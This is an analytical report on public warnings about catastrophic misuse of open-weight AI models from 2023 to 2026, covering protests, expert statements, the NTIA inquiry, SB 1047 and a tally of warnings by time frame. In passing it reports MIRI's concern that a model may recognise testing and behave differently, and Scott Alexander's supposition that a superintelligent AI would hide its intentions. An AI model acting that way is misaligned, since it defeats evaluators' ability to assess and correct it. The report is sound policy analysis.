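Two months later, the campaigner Holly Elmore organised a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco. She wrote in her call for people to join, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)* (Elmore, 2023), that "Meta's frontier AI models are fundamentally unsafe" because anyone with the weights could remove the safety measures. Two sentences later, she wrote that "even more advanced models" would have "more dangerous capabilities".

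The wording had changed by the time of the press release. In insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), the slogan was "Sharing model weights is fundamentally unsafe", so the objection was now to sharing weights rather than to the models themselves. Elmore said there that nobody can recall weights "even if it becomes clear the model is unsafe". This argument from irreversibility leaves open whether any model published so far was unsafe. She also objected to a remark she attributed to Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, that he would not worry about bad actors getting even AI with superhuman abilities.

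The press release mentioned biology but did not tie it to Llama 2. It said that researchers had found language models could help with phishing, cyberattacks, dangerous chemicals and the planning of biological attacks, and that the models would become more capable of malicious activities "over the coming years". Peter Park, an MIT researcher who supported the protest, said that "Llama 2 and successors" would likely let criminals and hostile states carry out fraud and propaganda campaigns "with unprecedented ease". His forecast covers a released model, but not biological attacks. The present harms he listed were non-consensual pornography, hateful content and graphic violence.

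Some of Elmore's allies disliked the original slogan. In the comments on *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wrote that current models were "not dangerous on anywhere near the level" that most people in AI safety worried about, and suggested making it very clear that the protest was about Meta's policy and the abilities future models could have. A reply argued that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that future releases would be more unsafe because of what the models themselves could do.

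The objector was not satisfied, and argued that using "unsafe" in both senses let campaigners make a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged. In five or ten years, proposals to prevent real catastrophes might then be less credible because of earlier claims "that have turned out to be false". Another commenter, who had worked in animal advocacy, thought this mattered little for a protest, and said that most of the public would hear only that the company's AI work was bad. The commenter thought that was enough to create pressure, and that precision could wait until it was time to draft laws.

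Protests may well work that way, but the objector had identified a real drawback, because later events can be evidence against a slogan about today's models. Journalists were at least cautious in this case. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*, which reposted an IEEE Spectrum article, reported that the protesters claimed Meta was spreading "potentially unsafe technology".

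### Nuclear weapons at Radio Shack

Geoffrey Hinton, whose question Bengio had repeated in the Senate, became the best-known critic of open weights. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and LeCun, and had left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. In 2023, Tech Monitor reported his view that people were more likely to exploit the technology if its code was freely available online.

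Hinton made a more dramatic comparison in public when LeCun asked whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He replied sarcastically, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too", according to Benzinga's *Let's open source nuclear weapons too*. He was attacking the idea that openness makes any technology safer, and his objection did not depend on whether a dangerous open model existed.

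Hinton stopped speaking hypothetically at a conference in Toronto on 9 February 2024. He said that publishing big models "is like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, reported that he urged regulators to keep the code of large language models closed. Hinton gave no date or probability, and specified only that the models were "big". For about a year, developers had been publishing models that most people would call big, so taken literally, his claim covered models already released.

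Hinton's comparison of publishing models to selling nuclear weapons in shops is an extreme claim if he meant it literally. If ordinary shops sold nuclear weapons, few people would expect a year to pass without an explosion. His own explanation was much milder. He said that bad actors could take the models and "fine-tune them for all sorts of bad things", which could mean anything from phishing to pandemics. The comparison is a possible claim about released models, but he may have meant only that publishing such models was reckless.

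Ten months later, in Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton was more specific about the harm. He said that people could already use AI to design "things like Covid" much more efficiently, and that "it's soon going to be relatively easy". He said one crazy person could then cause endless chaos. He also said that releasing the weights of a large model made this much easier, and called the practice "crazy".

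Hinton condemned conduct that was happening at the time, but he placed the worst of the danger in the near future, saying "soon" without giving a date. In the same interview, he guessed that there was a 50 percent chance of AI smarter than people within roughly four to 19 years. He gave no comparable estimate for a pandemic engineered with an open model.

David Evan Harris, a researcher who had worked at Meta, called open models "unsecured AI" in an IEEE Spectrum article in January 2024. He wrote that, "as things stand today", they posed an enormous risk that people could not yet contain. His warning was about the present, but it concerned open models as a class rather than a named model.

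Harris had very different harms in mind. To show what unsecured models might do, he invited readers to ask closed chatbots for a deadlier coronavirus, instructions for a bomb, naked pictures of an actor, and text messages to make swing-state voters angrier about immigration. Some of these harms were already common in 2024, but that doesn't show that anyone could get help with the coronavirus. Harris wanted the same remedies for all of them. According to Best of AI's summary, *Open source AI is uniquely dangerous*, his proposals included pausing all new releases of unsecured systems, licensing AI systems, and making people liable for misuse.

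### From DeepSeek to Claude Mythos

In February 2025, Amodei told the ChinaTalk podcast that DeepSeek's model had done worse at withholding dangerous biological information than any other model Anthropic had tested. But he said he did not think DeepSeek's models were literally dangerous yet.

Some of the most prominent forecasts of AI disaster hardly mentioned open models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, criticised Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* for not discussing them in nearly 20,000 words. The essay's main defences against biological misuse depended on a company controlling its model, so they would not work against someone running a downloaded copy. The post predicted that open models would stay only six to 12 months behind the best closed ones, but it did not support regulating open-source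 AI "today".

The post also quotes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. Kokotajlo thought a minor laboratory might publish an open equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 model in 2028. He expected that far more capable closed systems would by then probably detect any terrorists who used it to build a biological weapon, though he was not confident of this. His answer shows that someone can fear catastrophe from AI without expecting open weights to be the main cause.

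The warnings became much more concrete in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations so that they could repair their software. In October, Lambert (2026) collected three statements from that week in April in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*.

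| Speaker | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 7 April | Such capabilities spread to actors not committed to using them safely, which "will not be long" | The fallout "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, 9 April | Attackers have Claude Mythos | They get "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits", and "It would be chaos" |
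| Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, 10 April | Criminals or hostile state hackers get the model | "it would be an actual disaster" |

Mowshowitz thought Mythos would provide zero-day exploits for essentially all software. These exploits attack software through flaws that its makers don't yet know about.

These statements set a clearer threshold than anything the Senate heard in 2023 because they refer to the abilities of a real model, Mythos, that people could test. But Mythos was closed, and none of the three speakers was describing a model that the public could download. An open release would meet their conditions, but so would theft or a less careful company selling access.

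The three passages are less specific about the harm. "Disaster" and "chaos" could mean that hospitals and power stations fail, or that everyone who maintains software has several very expensive months. Lambert distinguished between technology companies having to work extra hard and "public infrastructure" going down. Only the second could amount to a catastrophe. None of the passages gives a probability, and the only indication of timing is Anthropic's phrase "will not be long".

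In April, Lambert summarised the case against open models as a fear that the world's digital infrastructure would not be ready in time for an open-weight version of Mythos. He found this more tangible than earlier fears about biology, but guessed that running such a model would take about 100 high-end chips and $10,000 a day. He wrote that this would not be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

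By the autumn, when Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, Lambert was saying that the people who gave warnings had predicted that current open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure. Critics replied that nobody had called an open Mythos a true disaster, so he looked for examples. Wiblin's sentence supports Lambert on that point, though Lambert thought Mowshowitz's was more reasonable. But these statements imply a prediction about GLM-5.3 only if it was as capable as Mythos, which was Lambert's own judgement. He also argued that what matters is how people hear a warning, regardless of the exact words. This is a good reason for speakers to be careful, since officials may act on the impression they get, but it doesn't help decide whether a warning was correct, because listeners can take it to mean almost anything.

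### Amodei's position in July 2026

That July, after reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that such models were "a public good" if they didn't have dangerous capabilities.

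His greatest fear was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether they published the weights made no difference to this fear. Open weights mattered more to his second fear, that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious problems of their own. He wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk" here because developers lose control of them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

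Amodei instead wanted governments to require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release. He rejected technology companies' claim, made in an open letter, that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

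Amodei's warning in mid-2026 was conditional on a model failing tests for dangerous capabilities, and he wrote that the tests should settle whether open models pose an increased risk. He named no open model that had reached the dangerous level and gave no new date for when one would, whereas in 2023 he had named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for. He was also more hopeful about a technical solution than in 2023, when he told senators to challenge the advocates of open release to find one. He now pointed to promising research, some of it by Anthropic, on making open models safer.

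## How many warnings were about released models, and how many about future ones?

The closest existing tallies sort opinions about open-weight models by whether the writer favoured openness or by who the writer was, not by whether the writer feared current models or future ones. The count below is therefore this report's own. It combines statements from the papers, hearings and interviews with a small sample of comments from a public inquiry that NTIA held in 2024.

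### The NTIA inquiry

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights and report back. NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, took written comments until 27 March 2024. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of weights and perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order gave the example of a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

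NTIA received 332 comments, though the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the number as 362. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) removed duplicates and counted 326, of which 241 came from individuals, 30 from firms and 25 from think tanks and research groups. She found that most people who commented publicly had a direct stake in the subject.

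Their views on openness were mostly favourable. *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports an AI model's estimate that about 80 percent of all 332 comments broadly supported open models. A second AI model agreed. The newsletter's writer, who had submitted a comment himself, had no time to check the estimates by hand, and his own impression was closer to 70 percent. He wrote that almost all the organisations in favour of bans or severe restrictions were non-profits focused on AI safety.

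The wider public may have felt differently. Aaronson cites a 2023 poll of 1,128 people in which 23 percent supported open-sourcing powerful AI models and 47 percent opposed it. The poll question included the opponents' argument that "these models are becoming dangerous", which could refer to current models, future ones or both.

In July 2024, NTIA advised the president not to restrict open weights "at this time". It wrote that there was not enough evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

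NTIA also wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons of mass destruction than they could get from the internet, but that future models might, especially if developers trained them on confidential data or greatly improved their multi-step reasoning. The claim about current models was too confident. On the same page, NTIA wrote that the comparison between open models and sources such as search engines "remains unclear", and in a note it offered AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, as a counterpoint. It also found the added risk of cyberattack unclear.

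The notes to NTIA's report quote dozens of public comments by name, although the main text says little about the public's response and Aaronson complains that the report included no details of it. Several commenters estimate that open models lag behind closed ones by between about six months and a year and a half. Meta replied that nobody could give a general estimate.

### Two comments that warned of catastrophe

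The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which works on the danger that people will lose control of AI smarter than themselves, wrote that current systems were probably not powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. It expected that future models would "very likely be dangerous" without security measures that nobody can enforce on published weights. It said it mainly wanted to set a good precedent for those models, and it counted the benefits to outside researchers as a reason to make current ones more open.

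Other parts of the comment are harder to classify. Asked about the risks of open weights, MIRI wrote that "for current AI systems" the main risk of catastrophic or societal-scale harm came from malicious people using them, for example for biological weapons or cyberattacks. MIRI may only have meant that misuse was the largest of several small risks, but someone who read only that answer would probably think MIRI was warning about models already available.

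MIRI also pointed out that a model can become more capable after its release. People find better ways to prompt it, connect it to other software or train it further, and no test can rule out such improvements. A released model that is harmless today could therefore become dangerous later without anyone publishing new weights, so a warning about future dangers may also apply to models already released.

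MIRI noted that Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from December 2023, seemed to match GPT-3.5, a closed model that it dated to March 2022. From this it estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about two years, so they might match the closed models of early 2024 by early 2026. But MIRI thought those closed models probably weren't catastrophic either, so it wasn't predicting a catastrophe by that date.

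The other comment is the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The centre wrote that, according to public information, current language models did not substantially help people plan biological attacks. It cited several small studies in which people with a leading model had no statistically significant advantage over people with only a search engine. It warned that the government should plan for a future with "a reasonable probability" that open models could meaningfully help people make and use biological weapons.

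The centre argued that the studies offered little reassurance about later models. Models were improving quickly, and nobody had measured how much more useful a model would be if someone deliberately trained it on virology. Laboratory skill was also becoming less of an obstacle, because machines could do a growing share of the work and researchers could rent them remotely.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also described a case in which users had extended an open model beyond its original training. The developers of Evo, an AI model for designing DNA and proteins, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data for safety reasons. Less than a month after they published the weights, someone had trained Evo on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center argued that a developer's decision to leave out an ability is "far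 from final" once the weights are public, but it did not suggest that this work was dangerous.

Two comments out of 332 are far too few to represent the inquiry, and both came from organisations that specialise in catastrophic risks. But they are full written answers to an official question, so they are a useful contrast with remarks that became famous for a striking comparison.

### Rules for the count

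- The unit is one public statement that publishing weights could lead to catastrophe. A text and its revision count once, as do the call and the press release for Elmore's protest at Meta.
- The speaker's own words must be available, in the original or as a direct quotation. This excludes the summary page for the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), which asks the government to keep the weights of "high-risk AI models" from becoming widely available but does not explain which models those are.
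- The harm must be a catastrophe, though vague words such as "disaster" and comparisons with nuclear weapons are enough. This excludes OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2, which concerned spam and fake news, and the senators' 2023 letter to Meta about fraud and harassment.
- The statement must be about AI models. Russell's uranium comparison was about legal liability and Hinton's joke about open-sourcing nuclear weapons was about openness in general, so neither counts.
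- A warning that a model's abilities will spread counts even if it doesn't mention weights, provided that publishing them is one way this could happen.
- "Two to three years" and "the next generation" are dates. "Soon" and "the near future" are not.

Many statements could belong to more than one kind, so each of these has a cautious reading and a bold one. Under the cautious reading, a statement belongs to the kind that would take longest to disprove, and under the bold reading, to the kind that events could disprove soonest. Loose phrases such as "within a few years" count as dates only under the bold reading.

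### The statements

When the last column has two entries, the first is the cautious reading. "Released" means a claim about a released model, "dated" means a claim that gives a date, "undated" means a claim about a threshold with no date, and "precedent" means a warning about precedent or irreversibility.

| Speaker | When | Model or level | Harm | Date or probability given | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
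| Wendy Hall | July 2023 | Llama 2, or open AI in general | Like a "template to build a nuclear bomb" | None | Undated / released |
| Dario Amodei | 25 July 2023 | Ever larger open models | Large-scale biological attacks | "Substantial risk" in two to three years, for frontier systems | Undated / dated |
| Yoshua Bengio | 25 July 2023 | "More capable" systems | Biological and cyberattacks | None | Undated |
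| Anthropic | 2023 | Frontier models without safeguards | Biological misuse | Two to three years | Dated |
| Seger and colleagues | September 2023 | Anthropic's safety level 3 | Tens of thousands of deaths, or comparable damage | "Near future"; "next generation" | Undated / dated |
| Holly Elmore | September 2023 | Meta's models and more advanced ones | Biological attacks, among other harms | "Over the coming years" | Precedent / released |
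| Gopal and colleagues | 1 November 2023 | "Future, more capable" models | Pandemic | None | Undated / released |
| A co-writer of the preprint by Gopal and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Llama 2 | Harm to everyone on Earth; like handing out dirty-bomb kits | Already happened | Released |
| Jeff Kaufman | 2023 | "Very good public models" | Biological attack by a "troll or committed zealot" | Pretty likely to become significantly easier "within a few years" | Undated / dated |
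| David Evan Harris | January 2024 | Open models as a class | Deadlier coronavirus, among lesser harms | "As things stand today" | Undated / released |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 9 February 2024 | "Big" models | Like nuclear weapons on sale in shops | None | Undated / released |
| MIRI | 27 March 2024 | Future, more powerful systems | Pandemic, attacks on infrastructure, human extinction | "Very likely" dangerous without safeguards | Undated / released |
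| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 27 March 2024 | Models that make pandemic pathogens much easier to create | Pandemic | "Reasonable probability"; "coming months and years" | Undated / dated |
| NTIA | July 2024 | Models with sensitive training data or much better reasoning | Weapons of mass destruction | None | Undated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | Large models | Viruses "like Covid" | "Soon" | Undated / released |
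| Dario Amodei | February 2025 | Models beyond DeepSeek's of the time | Biological weapons | None | Undated |
| Özcan and colleagues | July 2025 | None named | "Catastrophic misuse" | None | Undated / released |
| Writer of a forum post on near-future risks | February 2026 | Open models six to 12 months behind the best closed ones | Biological misuse | Only the lag | Undated / dated |
| Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview's abilities | Severe effects on economies, public safety and national security | "Will not be long" | Undated / dated |
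| Zvi Mowshowitz | 9 April 2026 | Claude Mythos | "Chaos" | None | Undated |
| Rob Wiblin | 10 April 2026 | Claude Mythos | "An actual disaster" | None | Undated |
| Dario Amodei | 27 July 2026 | Models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities | Biological and cyberattacks | None | Undated |

### The totals

Eight of the 22 statements fit only released models or only future ones, and the other 14 are ambiguous. Each cell below gives the cautious count, then the bold one.

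| Kind | 2023 | 2024 | 2025–2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about a released model | 1 / 4 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 9 |
| Dated claim | 1 / 4 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 7 |
| Undated threshold claim | 6 / 1 | 6 / 1 | 7 / 4 | 19 / 6 |
| Precedent or irreversibility | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| All statements | 9 | 6 | 7 | 22 |

Claims about future models, dated and undated, outnumber claims about released models by 20 to one on the cautious reading and 13 to nine on the bold one. The only unambiguous claim about a released model is the preprint co-writer's remark about Llama 2. None of the 22 statements gives a numerical probability of catastrophe.

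On the bold reading, the lead for future models depends partly on the rule about abilities spreading. Four of the statements, Anthropic's two and those by Mowshowitz and Wiblin, did not mention open weights. Without them, the bold reading gives nine claims each for released and future models. On the cautious reading, future models would still lead by 16 to one.

Warnings with a specific time frame are hard to find. Anthropic's 2023 estimate is the only clear one, since the similar figure Amodei gave in the Senate was not about open models. This leaves little basis for checking whether the warnings came true on time.

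Possible claims about released models seem to become rarer after 2024, but that could easily be because of which statements the table includes. Of the seven statements from 2025 and 2026, five came from Amodei, his company, or two commentators reacting to Claude Mythos in the same week. Lambert chose the three statements from that week to support an argument, so they are not a neutral sample.

### What the count cannot show

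These 22 statements over-represent famous remarks about open weights, and a comparison with nuclear weapons is more likely to become famous than a careful paragraph about future models. This may have inflated the number of possible claims about released models, since Hall's and Hinton's comparisons are both counted among them on the bold reading.

Repeated speakers affect the result in the other direction. Amodei and Anthropic account for five statements, all about future models on both readings. Hinton accounts for two, both about released models on the bold reading. If Amodei and Anthropic were counted as one speaker, and each speaker were counted once, the bold reading would give nine statements about future models and eight about released ones.

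The classifications also depend on judgement. Someone else might think that Harris's phrase "as things stand today" makes his warning clearly about current models, or might leave out Özcan and colleagues because they were arguing about what the absence of catastrophe proves. Changes like these could reverse a narrow lead under the bold reading, but would hardly affect the result under the cautious one.

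The NTIA comments could support a better count. Two people could independently sort a random sample by the models each writer feared, then compare their answers. They would need a large sample because most comments favoured openness and many may contain no warning of catastrophe. Hyperdimensional's AI-assisted tally took about an hour, and most of that time went to collecting files that the government's website offered as a bulk download.

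## Why did warnings about future models come with demands on present releases?

Most of the people who warned about future open-weight models wanted action before those models arrived. That is reasonable in principle, because precautions should be in place before the danger arises. But someone who hears a warning about an engineered pandemic, followed by a demand to stop publishing weights, will probably conclude that the weights already online could cause the pandemic.

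Some of the demands encouraged that conclusion. Only a week after Llama 2 came out, Bengio asked companies to stop releasing large models. Jeffrey Ladish, who heads a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers, had called on the government to block Llama 2's release.

MIRI was mainly concerned with future systems, but its proposed standard was hard to limit to them. It wanted developers to publish weights only if they were confident that doing so would cause no significant harm, and it thought nobody could currently be confident of that. Read strictly, the standard would rule out almost any release, even of the current models that MIRI saw good reasons to open.

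### The case for acting early

Nobody can recall published weights, so a rule that arrives after a dangerous release cannot undo it. Laws also change more slowly than AI. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models, in February 2024. The legislature passed it quickly, by September, but the bill left the first revision of its threshold until 2027. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoted a think tank's view that waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

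Developers may also fail to notice that a model has crossed a threshold until after they publish it. Users can improve a model after its release, and MIRI warned that a model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. MIRI cited Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as an early example of this behaviour.

Voluntary caution depends on every developer being careful. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe how OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 and deliberately trained a copy to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI judged the model not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues also argue to supporters of open models that a single major misuse could turn the public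 against all open models, so early standards might help preserve openness.

These are good reasons to test a model before publishing it, but weaker reasons to hold back a model that has passed its tests, because almost any software might have an undiscovered use.

### The case against acting early

A restriction burdens developers at once, while its benefits depend on a danger that may be years away or may never come. *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk* makes this complaint about SB 1047. Large companies can pay auditors and lobbyists, but many open-source contributors have no revenue, and uncertainty about the rules might be enough to make them stop.

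A rule about publishing weights would also affect developers unevenly. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes releasing a model (publishing it) from deploying it (running it in a product or service). Most of the largest companies deployed their best models without releasing them, so a law about release would hardly constrain them. The essay recommends regulating only deployment. That would protect open developers, but it would do little to prevent the catastrophes in the warnings, because a terrorist running a downloaded copy is unlikely to comply with rules on deployment.

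Restricting AI models may also be dangerous. According to *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), if AI becomes extremely powerful, restrictions would leave full access only to groups rich enough to train models or ruthless enough to steal them, and those groups could become more powerful than any state.

Opponents also have reason to doubt that governments would relax a rule once tests showed it was unnecessary. An official who loosens a rule shortly before a disaster will get the blame, but few people will notice the research that a needless rule prevented. Established companies may want to keep a rule that holds back their competitors. Seger and colleagues, who favoured government oversight, acknowledged that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage.

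### What the proposals would have covered

The proposals differed widely in how many existing models they would have affected. Three of them used compute as a rough measure of a model's power, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations in its training.

| Proposal | What would bring a model under it | Open models then available that met the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, 2023 | Strong performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks | Probably none |
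| Liability and insurance, 2023 | Any release or theft of weights | All, though harmless ones would pay nothing |
| Center for AI Safety's proposed rules, 2023 | 10²³ operations, or 80 billion weights, or 70 percent on a test of general knowledge | Llama 2, among others |
| Center for AI Policy's later proposal | 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 85 percent on the same test | Falcon 180B |
| Harris's pause, January 2024 | Any new release of an "unsecured" system | Every new release, whatever its abilities |
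| SB 1047, 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | None |

Seger and colleagues asked developers to assess risks before release, and to be more thorough with models likely to be highly capable, which they distinguished from "present-day foundation models". They argued that testers should be able to retrain the model, because outsiders would do so as soon as they had the weights. If a model proved too risky, the developer should share it in some other way. Seger and colleagues discussed fines, licences and liability, but did not recommend a particular mix.

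Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) modeled their proposal in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* on the liability rules for nuclear power, under which a plant's owner pays for an accident regardless of fault. A developer that published its weights, or let someone steal them, would be liable for any foreseeable catastrophe above a set level of deaths or damage, even if someone else had removed the safeguards. The developer would have to carry insurance or face severe criminal penalties. Insurers would charge more for more dangerous models, and nothing for a model with "no feasible path to catastrophe".

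In theory, that makes the scheme adjust to the evidence. But Gopal and colleagues had just reported that a modified Llama 2 could guide some users along a path to a pandemic virus in 30 minutes. An insurer who believed them would almost certainly have charged to cover a similar model.

SB 1047 was much more clearly about future models. Committee staff described its targets as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", with about ten times the compute of any model at the time. SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?* reported that no publicly available model met the bill's threshold, and quoted Wiener's assurance that existing public releases "would not be covered by the bill". The dataset *Compute-intensive models* lists Meta's largest open model that year, Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38 percent of the threshold.

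The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers of models above the threshold to test them and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from biological or similar weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparably grave harm. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, which is close to the comparison that critics had found missing from the research papers. Developers had to be able to shut down their models, but this requirement covered only the copies they controlled. They could publish a model unless it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

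Passing might have been very hard for a future open model, though. The June draft left the original developer responsible for copies that other people retrained with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the compute that brought a model under the bill. Committee staff doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of such copies, since OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. They also conceded that models at the compute threshold might be "completely harmless", or that smaller ones might be dangerous, and proposed letting a regulator adjust the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to Longterm Wiki.

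Some proposals would have come very close to banning the open models people were already using, although defenders of the AI safety movement sometimes said that nobody had tried to do so. The Center for AI Safety proposed a compute limit one thousandth of the one in SB 1047, a bill its Action Fund later co-sponsored. Llama 2 exceeded the proposed limit, and critics said that no open-weight developer could meet the requirements for models above it. The Center for AI Policy at first wanted a new agency to regulate models like Llama 2, then proposed a higher threshold above which nobody could publish weights. People at the campaign group PauseAI suggested requiring government approval to train models with more than about one billion weights, which would have included GPT-2. These rules could have stopped the next model like Llama 2, though none could have removed Llama 2 itself from circulation.

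### The dispute of July 2026

By 2026, open models were much closer to the best closed ones. In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). While officials in Washington considered how to respond, the head of a group representing nearly 200 start-ups said a ban on open models would be "an existential threat" to hundreds of companies.

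On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon, with OpenAI joining later. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of them. But they urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions", arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

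Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Amodei's call for mandatory testing three days later was partly a reply to it. He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also said the testing would have to be global to work, which meant China would have to agree.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what should count as enough evidence. The companies wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". For Amodei, the purpose of laboratory testing was to show that a model has a dangerous ability before anyone uses it to cause harm. He did not say what result would count as passing, or what should happen to an open model that failed. The obvious answer is that its developer should not publish it, so mandatory testing could stop some releases without banning open weights in general. The requirement would presumably have applied to Kimi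 K3.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US government had not imposed a blanket ban on Chinese open models by mid-October and was instead relying on measures such as restrictions on government purchases.

### Waiting for a first small disaster

The blogger Scott Alexander thought people could issue the warning without the demand. In August 2026, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open weights probably could not last, but that people who shared his worries should not use their political influence to ban them. He wrote that they should instead tell the public, "here is our honest prediction, but we take no action".

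He reasoned that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after one, as it did after the September 11 attacks. He therefore thought campaigning in advance made sense only if waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late. He thought it would be too late in the case of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. But he expected open weights to add little to that danger, because closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which would give some warning. Epoch AI puts the average lag at three months, which would halve the warning time.

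Alexander thought that if criminals used open models for hacking, companies would lose billions of dollars and the government would step in long before the internet collapsed. Biological attacks worried him more, but most attackers have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. He argued that AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax campaign might then kill two people instead of one, and the government would panic and ban open models.

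He conceded that progress might be too fast for this. Biological attacks are so rare that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If attempts happen at random about once every five years, and AI takes two years to get from one level to the other, the chance of at least one attempt in that time is only about 33 percent. Alexander replied that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If it tripled their frequency, the chance would rise to about 70 percent, which still leaves a substantial risk of no warning.

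Alexander's other reply, that hacking alone would get people's attention, is stronger because hackers attack someone every day. But both replies depend on a ban working after the first disaster. A ban could not recall the models already published, and he notes that the best open models come from China, where an American ban would not stop the next release.

### Did the demands fit the warnings?

A demand is consistent with a warning about future models if it exempts harmless present models, or if it puts little burden on them while preparing for later ones. The risk assessments that Seger and colleagues proposed meet that standard. SB 1047 does too, since it covered no existing open model. Its weakness was that it relied on compute, which is a crude measure of danger.

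The proposal by Gopal and colleagues is consistent in principle with a warning about future models, because developers of harmless models would pay nothing. In practice, it would probably have imposed costs on developers of models like Llama 2. That fits the preprint's stronger remarks about present danger better than its statement that current models had arguably not crossed the threshold.

Bengio's demand matched his warning about disinformation, but not his later remarks about biological weapons. Ladish was also consistent, because he feared Llama 2 itself, though the harm he predicted was financial, possibly more than a billion dollars. Justifying the Center for AI Safety's limit or Harris's pause would have required evidence that models like Llama 2 were already dangerous. A worry about precedent could also justify stopping a harmless model, but then campaigners should say that the model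 is harmless.

Amodei's 2026 demand applied to existing models, but it was consistent with his conditional warning because he asked for tests to establish whether the condition had been met.

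## Which capability levels did the warnings name, and how can they be measured?

Most of the warnings did not define which test result would show that a model was too dangerous to publish, so testing could not settle the question. They used terms such as "highly capable" or "more capable", and two careful people could disagree about whether those terms fit the same model. By 2025, some writers and companies were describing the level well enough, at least in biology, for researchers to design an experiment to test for it.

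### "As well as, or better than, a human"

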